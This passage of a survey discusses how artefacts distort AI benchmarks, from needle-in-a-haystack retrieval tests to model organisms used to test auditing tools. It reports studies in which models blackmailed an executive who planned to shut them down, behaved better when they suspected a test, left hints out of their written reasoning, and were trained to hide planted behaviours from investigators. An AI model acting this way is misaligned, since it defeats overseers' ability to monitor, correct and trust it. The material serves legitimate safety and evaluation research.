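### What a perfect score shows

A model can do very well on these tests with little general ability. In *Forgetting Transformer*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) trained models with 760 million parameters, small by current standards, on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Their new design found the needle almost perfectly within that length, both in the standard test and in an "easy mode" where the needle contains the question as well as the answer. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model found the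 sandwich sentence at every depth in texts of up to 34,000 tokens.

Bayram's experiments show that the passphrase test can depend on a small set of attention heads that copy text from a distance. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Bayram looked for heads that attended mainly to the needle when the model answered, and found 87 among the 1,024 in OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. Disabling them cut accuracy on the test from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

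Copying a detail from much earlier in a text is still a real ability. Lin and colleagues found that Mamba-2 and other recurrent models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, did poorly even on texts no longer than their training texts. A model that can't find a passphrase will probably struggle with anything else that depends on one detail in a long text.

Understanding a long text usually means combining passages, or noticing that a later one changes the meaning of an earlier one. The needle test requires neither, because a model can ignore everything in the essays except one sentence. *NExtLong* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects results for texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in which GPT-4o averaged 98.2 on synthetic recall tasks and 47.6 on questions about long documents. The two kinds of task may not be scored in the same way, so the size of the gap means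 little, but the results do show that a model with near-perfect recall scores can still do poorly on other long-text tasks.

A conspicuous needle can also make a score too low. *TimeStampEval* (2025) mentions that Claude 2.1 scored only 27% on an early needle test. Anthropic, the model's developer, argued in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023) that the model was reluctant to base an answer on one sentence that looked out of place. When Anthropic started the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence, the score rose to 98%. The model could therefore find most of the needles it had failed to report, which makes this a case of Messick's construct-irrelevant difficulty.

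### Taking away the shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the needle but removes the words it shared with the question. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to connect the two through the fact that the museum is in Helsinki. Word overlap between question and needle is 0.905 in the original test and 0.069 in NoLiMa, where 1 means that all the question's words appear in the needle. The haystacks are randomly combined passages from books.

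GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models' scores fell further. When Modarressi and colleagues put matching words back into the question, models scored much higher at the same lengths.

Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, objected that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as search. That is true of the test as a whole, but it can't explain the decline, because the questions need the same knowledge at every length and GPT-4o almost always had it when the text was short. Longer text probably makes it harder to recall the fact about the museum when nothing in the question points to the sentence that mentions it.

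Words shared between the question and the needle can make a model seem better at retrieval than it is. According to *TimeStampEval*, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 found every needle anywhere in a text of a million tokens. On NoLiMa, where the question and needle share few words, it scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of that length.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of a million characters and requires the model to cite the line that supports its answer, which helps to tell lucky guesses from answers based on the text. It also adds a second needle that states the missing fact, correctly in one version and contrary to common knowledge in another. A model that follows the false statement must have used the text, because its own knowledge would lead to a different answer.

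### Varying the similarity of needle and haystack

NoLiMa treats shared wording as either present or absent. Hong, Troynikov and Huber varied it by degrees in *Context Rot*, which Chroma published in July 2025. They took two haystacks, Graham's essays and a set of research papers, and wrote one question and eight needles for each. The question for the essays was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. All eight needles answered it, some in nearly the same words and others less directly. To measure how similar each needle was to the question, they turned both into vectors with five models and averaged the cosine similarities, which ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles.

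Hong and colleagues tested 18 models with 8 text lengths and 11 needle positions. On short texts, the better models could answer even when the needle was least like the question. As the text grew, performance fell faster for the less similar needles. Only the filler grew, while each needle and question stayed the same, so this is good evidence that similar wording matters more in longer texts. Most of the results are given only as charts. Chroma also has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, though it published the code.

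To test the effect of a change of topic, they put both sets of needles into both haystacks.

| Haystack | Needles | Similarity of needles to haystack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | About writing | 0.529 | Worse |
| Essays | About research | 0.368 | Clearly better |
| Research papers | About research | 0.654 | Nearly the same |
| Research papers | About writing | 0.394 | Nearly the same |

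Hong and colleagues call the effect non-uniform and draw no general conclusion from two topics. Their results still fit the idea that a needle is easier to find when its topic differs from the haystack's, though two haystacks are too few to be sure. The research needles had an advantage among the essays, where they were out of place, but not among the research papers, where they blended in. They were somewhat closer to their question in wording (0.521 to 0.829), which may have made them easier to find anywhere, but that alone should have given them the same advantage in both haystacks.

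All 18 models did better at finding the needle when the sentences of the haystack essays were shuffled. This is surprising because a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent essay, which should make it stand out more than it does among shuffled sentences. The break in the flow of ideas doesn't seem to be what makes a needle easy to find, and Hong and colleagues have no explanation for the result.

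They also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question, such as one giving the best writing tip from a college *professor*. One distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. The distractors share the needle's topic, format and most of its words, so the model has to tell them apart by what each sentence states.

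### Results from 2026

Some newer benchmarks remove the irrelevant filler that a needle can stand out from. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) replaces it with documents that nearly answer the question. In *NeedleChain* (2025), each sentence gives one person's earnings in terms of another's, so the model needs every sentence to follow the chain.

The questions in *CorpusQA* (2026) require analysis across a whole collection of documents, and *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests models as agents carrying out tasks in environments whose descriptions grow longer.

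| Test | Model | Score with less text | Score with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | GPT-4o | 99.3 (short texts) | 69.7 (32,000 tokens) |
| CorpusQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 (128,000 tokens) | 50.7 (1 million tokens) |
| LOCA-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 (8,000 tokens) | 34.0 (128,000 tokens) |

The last two declines don't measure the effect of length alone. A larger collection contains more facts to combine, and a longer environment gives an agent more to deal with, so the work may also get harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens. Several of the leading models did quite well on the basic tasks, but performance collapsed when the tasks became harder in ways other than length.

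Natural texts have their own difficulties. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which uses real online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0%, or 66.7% when it reasoned in writing first. *LiveLongBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval of facts that sellers had mentioned in live shopping broadcasts, such as a product's price. Four commercial models scored between 28.5 and 65.8 on these tasks, and people scored 92.1. Nobody had inserted the facts, but the transcripts are also repetitive and full of unfinished sentences, so the low scores can't be attributed only to the lack of a conspicuous target.

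Hong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the question the same and removing the irrelevant text. They asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, providing either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. For the Claude models, much of the gap came from replies that the history lacked the information when it was there.

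### Hints that suggest an answer

Other researchers insert a cue to test whether a model's explanation will mention that the cue influenced its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor models would like to rely on that text. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added cues such as a remark that the user thinks a particular option is right. The models often switched to the suggested option and wrote a justification for it. Only one of the 426 explanations supporting such answers mentioned the cue.

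Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the same idea on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer left in a file's metadata. Each model answered every question with and without the hint. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

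This measurement assumes that the hint caused the switch, but models sometimes change their answers by chance. Chen and colleagues estimate how often from switches to options that the hint did not suggest. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the suggested option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. The share of switches to the suggested option that the hint really caused is then about

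α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p),

and dividing the raw rate of mentions by α corrects for chance. Suppose that, on 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the suggested option 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. Chance would then account for about 5 of the 30 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 cases, the raw rate is 33% and the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

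The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the wrong options, which is doubtful when one option is especially tempting. A second assumption is that a model that used the hint could have reported it. The hint might instead make one option seem more plausible before the model writes anything, as the order of mention influenced the answers in Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons. The written reasoning would then be incomplete, but the omission would not necessarily be deliberate.

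The main objection is that a model can follow a blunt hint, such as a professor's answer, without writing out any reasoning. Its failure to mention the hint therefore reveals little about tasks it can only do by working through them in writing. Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They limit their pessimism to settings like theirs, where the reasoning isn't necessary, and say that monitoring it can still reveal unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

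METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used a similar set-up but made some hints so complex that the models had to work out in writing which answer the hints pointed to. The models almost always acknowledged using these complex hints. The low rates in the earlier study therefore depend heavily on how easy the hints were to use.

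Easy hints are still a reasonable stand-in for many real influences on an answer, such as a user's evident opinion, which also need no calculation, but they are a poor stand-in for a plan with many steps. A hint that must be decoded has the opposite weakness, because a model can hardly decode it in writing without mentioning it.

### When the model notices the test

The features that make a needle easy to find can also reveal that it was inserted as a test. *TimeStampEval* notes that Claude 3 Opus could flag sentences that seemed out of place. In an example that Anthropic published in 2024, the model found a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and suggested that someone might have inserted it to test whether the model was paying attention.

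Hong and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to copy long strings of one repeated word with a single different word among them. Claude Opus 4 refused in 2.89% of attempts. In one refusal, it wrote that such a request could be a way to test whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. They sensibly left the refusals out of the scores and reported them separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can copy the text.

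Recognising a test matters more when the benchmark measures how a model behaves. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Because the models were asked directly, the result measures their ability to recognise tests, not how often they would consider the possibility unprompted.

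*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides evidence on how recognising a test relates to behaviour. Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

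The difference is large, but Lynch and colleagues did not assign the belief at random. A model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to write that the situation is real, and what it writes may not be what drives its actions. Anthropic offered more direct evidence in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report released with the model. Its researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising fake or suspicious scenarios, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Apparently, the model had behaved well in those tests partly because they looked artificial.

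Contrived details can also push the result the other way. In the blackmail scenario, the shutdown and the affair appear within a handful of emails, whereas a real inbox would bury them among hundreds of irrelevant messages. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that putting the important facts so close together may have made blackmail unusually salient, or led the model to treat the affair as a detail it was meant to use. The scenario's artificiality could therefore lower the rate of blackmail in runs where the model suspects a test and raise it in runs where the model does what the scenario seems to call for.

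## Behaviours trained into models to test auditing tools

The blackmail scenario put an ordinary model in an artificial situation, whereas tests of auditing tools usually use a model that is itself artificial. An auditing tool helps an investigator find out whether a language model has a hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests when it discusses policy. Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's hidden behaviours, so when a tool finds nothing in one, researchers can't tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find. They therefore test the tool on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known behaviour, and count how often an investigator using the tool can identify that behaviour.

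### An auditing benchmark

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a fictional model made by a fictional company called Nexus Research.

The behaviours come from finetuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Finetuning is narrow when most of that data concerns a single subject or habit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the organisms on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

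Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them to conceal it. They trained some only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and others with KTO, a method that also penalises bad examples, in this case confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the organism and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a judge model decided whether any matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

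The organism's training affected success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on organisms trained on documents and taught to imitate non-revealing answers, but only 22.2% on those trained on conversations and with KTO. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the organisms trained with KTO. A benchmark with only the easiest group would have made these tools look useful in general.

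The best tool made the organism continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. It reached 58.0% overall, but 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the rest. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. A behaviour that emerged in ordinary training would not come with such documents, so some of the tool's success probably reflects how the organisms were made.

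For *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench organisms trained on documents, without telling them that they were PRISM-4. PRISM-4 or Nexus still appeared in 15.2% of the completions. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery organism cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise. In a sample of 300 completions that mentioned either name, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. An investigator who reads one of these descriptions can name the behaviour without seeing the model exhibit it.

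### Reading the trace in the activations

A model organism can give itself away even on text that has nothing to do with its behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 unrelated texts and compared their activations. Let h⁰ⱼ be the original model's activations at token j, taken from its middle layer, and h¹ⱼ those of the finetuned model. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference

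δ̄ⱼ = (1/10,000) Σ (h¹ⱼ − h⁰ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the texts. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the shift that the finetuned model makes whatever it reads.

To translate this shift into words, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also amplified it by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". When they amplified the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a text about a cake-baking method. Another model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and its shift produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

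Minder and colleagues studied 33 organisms based on 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how much the shift revealed about the finetuning, they had GPT-5 investigate each organism and describe what it had been finetuned for. GPT-5 could ask both the original and the finetuned model a limited number of questions. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more required specific details.

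| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator with the activation differences did more than twice as well on the broad objective and, by Minder and colleagues' count, over 30 times better on details, despite asking far fewer questions. The advantage on details is certainly large, but the factor of 30 is unstable because it is calculated against a success rate of only 1%. One organism out of 33 would already be 3%, so the 1% presumably represents one or two of the 165 individual runs.

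Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind in models after broad chat training, and a weaker one in models adapted to a field, so these results are less encouraging for auditing models with ordinary training. They also compared some organisms with a version of the model from before its chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant, but the narrow subject still dominated it. The shift is therefore a synthetic artefact in the same sense as the pasted dogs, because it points to the answer much more reliably in model organisms than it would in a broadly trained model.

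### Overfitting to one subject

Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting, which means learning something that helps on the training data but not elsewhere. If every document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by biasing its predictions towards cakes at every token. Nothing in the data penalises this constant bias, and it is so simple that a network can easily learn it.

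To test the explanation, they removed the shift and measured how well the model predicted text without it. They replaced the finetuned activations h¹ with

h̃ = P h⁰ + (I − P) h¹, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. The modified model therefore takes that part from the original model and the rest from the finetuned one. If activations had only two components and δ̄ pointed along the first, then h⁰ = (1, 3) and h¹ = (5, 2) would give h̃ = (1, 2).

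In all three small models that Minder and colleagues tested, removing the shift worsened predictions on the finetuning documents. In two of the models, it also improved predictions on unrelated web text, as expected if the shift reflects overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, it made predictions on web text slightly worse, but replacing activations along arbitrary directions worsened them about as much. Finetuning had changed that model so much that any replacement disrupted it.

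If a uniform subject causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into 40,000 finetuning documents. Adding just 4,000 reduced the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no investigator averaged a grade above 2. However, the added texts also weakened the planted false facts, most clearly in a small Llama model whose trace disappeared with the first 4,000 texts. Weaker behaviour should leave less for a tool to find, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from a more realistic organism.

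### Matching organisms on how often they misbehave

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by comparing organisms that show a behaviour equally often. They chose three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, until organisms with the same quirk had similar quirk expression rates (the share of responses to relevant prompts that show the quirk). Nearly all the rates ended up within 6 percentage points of a reference organism's, and on unrelated prompts the quirks appeared only 0.14% of the time on average.

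The 61 organisms were trained from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven methods. Six methods finetuned a model on conversations, documents or preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), each with and without unrelated data. Training on preference pairs usually means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk added to some of the data. Of the seven, it most closely resembles how a quirk might arise by accident.

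Even when expression rates were matched, some organisms were much easier to read than others. The ranking of the training methods varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models. Integrated DPO was the most consistent, usually giving the lowest or second-lowest scores for two of the four main tools. Training the cake organisms on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation, at least for that quirk. When Szablewski and colleagues produced new training data for the submarine quirk with a different procedure, the resulting organisms were generally harder to read at the same expression rate.

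A tool's score on one organism may therefore depend as much on the training data as on the tool. Matching equalises how often a quirk appears but not how it appears. Szablewski and colleagues had to exclude the submarine organisms trained on documents because an investigator could guess some of their quirks from ordinary replies.

### Organisms that learn from other organisms

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the responses of another, the teacher. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students this way. They started each student from a different base model than its teacher because a student with the same base can pick up the teacher's traits even from data that seems unrelated. For example, one model learned to like cats from training on numbers.

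They tested the students with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Accuracy is the share of judgements in which an investigator using the oracle identified the quirk.

| Organisms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
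| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training data is stylistically odd. A student model is trained only on the teacher's replies, where the quirk appears among otherwise normal text, and not on the invented documents. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the style.

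The low scores make distilled organisms a demanding test that needs few resources, but they don't show that the organisms are realistic, because nobody knows how easy it would be to read a quirk that arose by itself. Integrated DPO has a better claim to realism because of how it works, not its scores.

### Does mixing in unrelated data help?

Szablewski and colleagues also tested Minder and colleagues' remedy by mixing quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

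The disagreement with the earlier finding may be smaller than it looks. Minder and colleagues let the behaviour weaken as they added data, which could itself leave a tool less to find, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held its rate constant. The tools also differed. Minder and colleagues mainly translated activation differences into words or amplified them. When Szablewski and colleagues used a similar tool to translate the differences into words, many results were too close to noise to use, but the remaining scores tended to be lower after mixing. Mixing probably weakens the constant shift without making an organism harder to audit with every tool.

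Mixing in unrelated data can also add a trace of its own. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six of their comparisons, mixing in chat data made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts were bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour, while Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so. But the medical organisms had almost no readable shift in their activations before mixing, so there was little for it to remove.

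### Damage to the rest of the model

Narrow finetuning can also harm abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied Pando, a set of organisms that follow hidden rules to decide whether to buy a car. The organisms' makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, they give no reasons, so an investigator has less to work with than with a real model. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the organisms with DPO to follow the same rules, the organisms regained much of their lost ability to hold a conversation and reason naturally.

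They propose checking every organism against the original model on three criteria.

| Criterion | What Wang and colleagues measure |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it appears with its trigger, and how often without it |
| General capabilities survive | Knowledge, quality of conversation and, where relevant, skill in a field such as medicine |
| Outputs are natural | Whether a judge model can tell the organism's reasoning from the original's, and whether activation differences reveal the planted behaviour |

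In these checks on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, the logit lens, a tool that converts activations directly into words, worked best on those closest to the original model. Its performance correlated with the organisms' general knowledge (0.76), conversation quality (0.61) and naturalness of reasoning (0.58). One possible reason is that the conversion works less well when finetuning has disturbed the activations.

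The correlations don't establish that damage was the cause. The 19 organisms also differ in quirk and training method, and either could affect both the checks and the tool. Among the medical organisms, the direction of the relationship differed between the two biases. A related tool uncovered more in racial-bias organisms that had kept more medical skill (correlation 0.49), but less in gender-bias organisms that had kept more conversational quality (−0.40).

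Damage can also make it unclear what an investigator is supposed to find. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers that take position k, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

and e raised to the power of H is the effective number of positions. Twenty identical answers give 1, and an even split between two positions gives 2. The commercial models they tested averaged about 1.06. Narrowly finetuned models had between about 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions. One, trained to write insecure code, described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was.

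Another model organism is supposed to have adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. Like the constant lean towards cakes, this seems to be a tendency to bring up the training subject in almost any context rather than a stable view of itself. An investigator who reported a hidden persona would receive full marks even though that description does not fit the model.

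Some apparent damage to model organisms comes from simple errors in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that organisms trained with KTO often continued past their own reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to the 11.2% of KTO training pairs that had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the organisms and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected organism, the share of faulty responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

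How serious the remaining damage is depends on what one expects of an organism. Arcadia Alignment reported that one of the smaller AuditBench organisms used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before finetuning. An AuditBench researcher replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had based their main results on Llama. Another reader objected that a model trained to flatter can be expected to follow instructions less exactly. But the same reader thought the loss of consistent preferences, which Arcadia Alignment found in almost every organism, might point to something real. This loss is the best-supported part of the criticism, because later work has also found it in AuditBench-style organisms.

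### Errors in opposite directions

An auditing tool looks better than it is when it detects a trace instead of the behaviour. It can also look weaker than it is, because damage has left the organism unable to explain its behaviour or has made its activations harder to interpret. Both problems can occur in the same set of organisms.

Suppose a tool would find a certain behaviour in 40% of realistic models. In a set of organisms, a trace reveals the behaviour in half the cases, and damage reduces the tool's success on the other half from 40% to 20%. The tool then scores 60% (50% plus half of 20%), which is 20 points too high. If the builder removes the trace but not the damage, the score drops to 20%, which is 20 points too low.

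The two errors can also distort comparisons between tools. A tool that reads activation differences benefits from the constant shift, while an investigator limited to conversation is hindered most by damage that leaves the organism unable to converse. The comparison would then favour the activation tool. But damage sometimes helps an investigator, for example when an organism recites its training documents unprompted. A low score on organisms made harder to audit is therefore difficult to interpret unless the builder has also checked their capabilities.

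### Merging and grafting

Wang and colleagues reduce damage by moving a finetuned model part of the way back to the original. If W₀ stands for the original model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and W₁ for the finetuned model's weights, the merged weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q lies between 0 and 1. A weight that finetuning had changed from 0.50 to 0.60 would become 0.58 with a q of 0.8. The method works if the behaviour survives a smaller change better than the damage does.

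In an organism that favours aggressive treatment for young patients, the behaviour appeared in 72% of relevant cases before merging. It stayed at about 75% with q as low as 0.8, but fell below the required level at 0.6 and lower. As q fell, accuracy on medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's level, though some of that recovery may have come after the behaviour was already too weak. Across all three medical biases, merged organisms had the best combined scores on the checks for capability and naturalness.

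It is doubtful that merging also removes the trace. Merging shrinks the activation shift but probably leaves its direction much the same, and Minder and colleagues' method rescales the shift before reading it anyway. This can't be tested on the medical organisms, because their activations revealed almost nothing even before merging.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid finetuning the finished assistant at all. They train on the invented documents using an earlier version of the model, from before it became an assistant. They then add the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished assistant's weights, θ:

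θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ.

A method called grafting was tested on four AuditBench behaviours. Ordinary finetuning on invented documents had the side effect of making the models more likely to treat other fictional things as real. Qwen3-14B put the probability that Harry Potter is real at 55% after ordinary finetuning and 25% after grafting, compared with 1% originally. Its score for consistency of preferences fell from 65.3 to 33.4 with ordinary finetuning, but only to 44.5 with grafting.

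In the larger Llama model, grafting produced weaker planted behaviours than ordinary finetuning. On a scale where the original model scored 27.2, the finetuned model scored 74.6 and the grafted model 42.5. The weaker behaviour could partly explain why grafting did less damage, though the grafted model treated the invented entities from the documents as real to the same degree. The difference in behaviour almost disappeared once Nutter and colleagues added the concealment training, which includes examples of the behaviour.

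### Behaviours that nobody planted

Another way to avoid these problems is to test tools on behaviours that models already have. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model search responses to real users' prompts for something unexpected, then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The experiment supplies a correct answer against which tools can be tested, even though nobody planted the behaviour.

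Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools that describe activations, including activation oracles. All three had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier studies, but none improved the predictions in this test, which used two target models and predictors from three companies.

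Planted behaviours may make the tools look more effective than they are, which could explain this result, but so could the change in task. An investigator of a model organism has to discover an unknown behaviour, and a description of its subject is often enough. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the behaviour is already visible in the conversation, and the predictor has to work out its cause. When an edit did change the behaviour, one of the tools explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to set the same prediction task for planted behaviours, or have investigators search for unplanted ones without being shown them.

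## How artefacts change scores and rankings

If every model uses an artefact equally, all their scores can rise without changing their order, but if only some models use it, a weaker model can rank above a stronger one. A simple formula shows how large these effects can be.

### A formula for the score

Let q be the share of a benchmark's items that contain a usable artefact, and let u be how often a model follows it on those items. When the model follows the artefact, its success rate is a. Otherwise its success rate is θ, which stands for its real ability. The expected score is

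S = qu·a + (1 − qu)·θ.

Suppose 40% of the items contain an artefact (q = 0.4). The table compares three models on a benchmark where the artefact nearly always points to the right answer (a = 0.95) and on one where it nearly always points to a wrong answer (a = 0.05).

| Model | Ability (θ) | Follows the artefact (u) | Score if a = 0.95 | Score if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Always | 0.74 | 0.38 |
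| B | 0.70 | Never | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | Always | 0.80 | 0.44 |

A beats B when the artefact favours right answers, although B is better at the task. When the artefact favours wrong answers, A scores 0.38 and looks much weaker than it is.

The formula can be rearranged to give the size of the distortion:

S − θ = qu(a − θ).

A helpful artefact therefore raises the scores of weak models most, and a model with an ability of 0.95 would gain nothing from this one. Models A and C both always follow the artefact, which narrows the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.06 but leaves C ahead. A overtakes B only if qu exceeds 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. With q at 0.4, A would have to follow the artefact on more than 71% of the items that contain it. If it did so on only half of them, it would score 0.67 and still rank below B.

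The formula assumes that items with the artefact are otherwise as hard as the rest and that the artefact works equally well for every model that follows it. It also treats u and θ as unrelated, which is often wrong. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger language models relied less on surface cues, whereas Qraitem and colleagues found that larger image encoders were more susceptible to added text. An artefact can therefore exaggerate or reduce the difference between strong and weak models.

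Another assumption is that a model that follows the artefact ignores everything else. Some models may use it only when they can't work out the answer. If such a model would otherwise get those items wrong, its success rate on items with the artefact is θ + (1 − θ)a, so the artefact can raise its score but can't lower it. Model A would then score about 0.75 with the helpful artefact and 0.61 with the misleading one.

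A benchmark result gives only the score, S. A score of 0.74 could come from model A, or from a model with an ability of 0.74 that ignores the artefact. Telling the two models apart requires a second test in which the artefact is absent or points the other way. For example, the lead of models trained on rule-made captions shrank on SugarCrepe.

### Four kinds of validity

*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) surveys the flaws that researchers have found in language model benchmarks and sorts them by the kind of validity each one undermines. The last column applies these categories to models A and B.

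| Validity | Question | What can go wrong with A and B |
|---|---|---|
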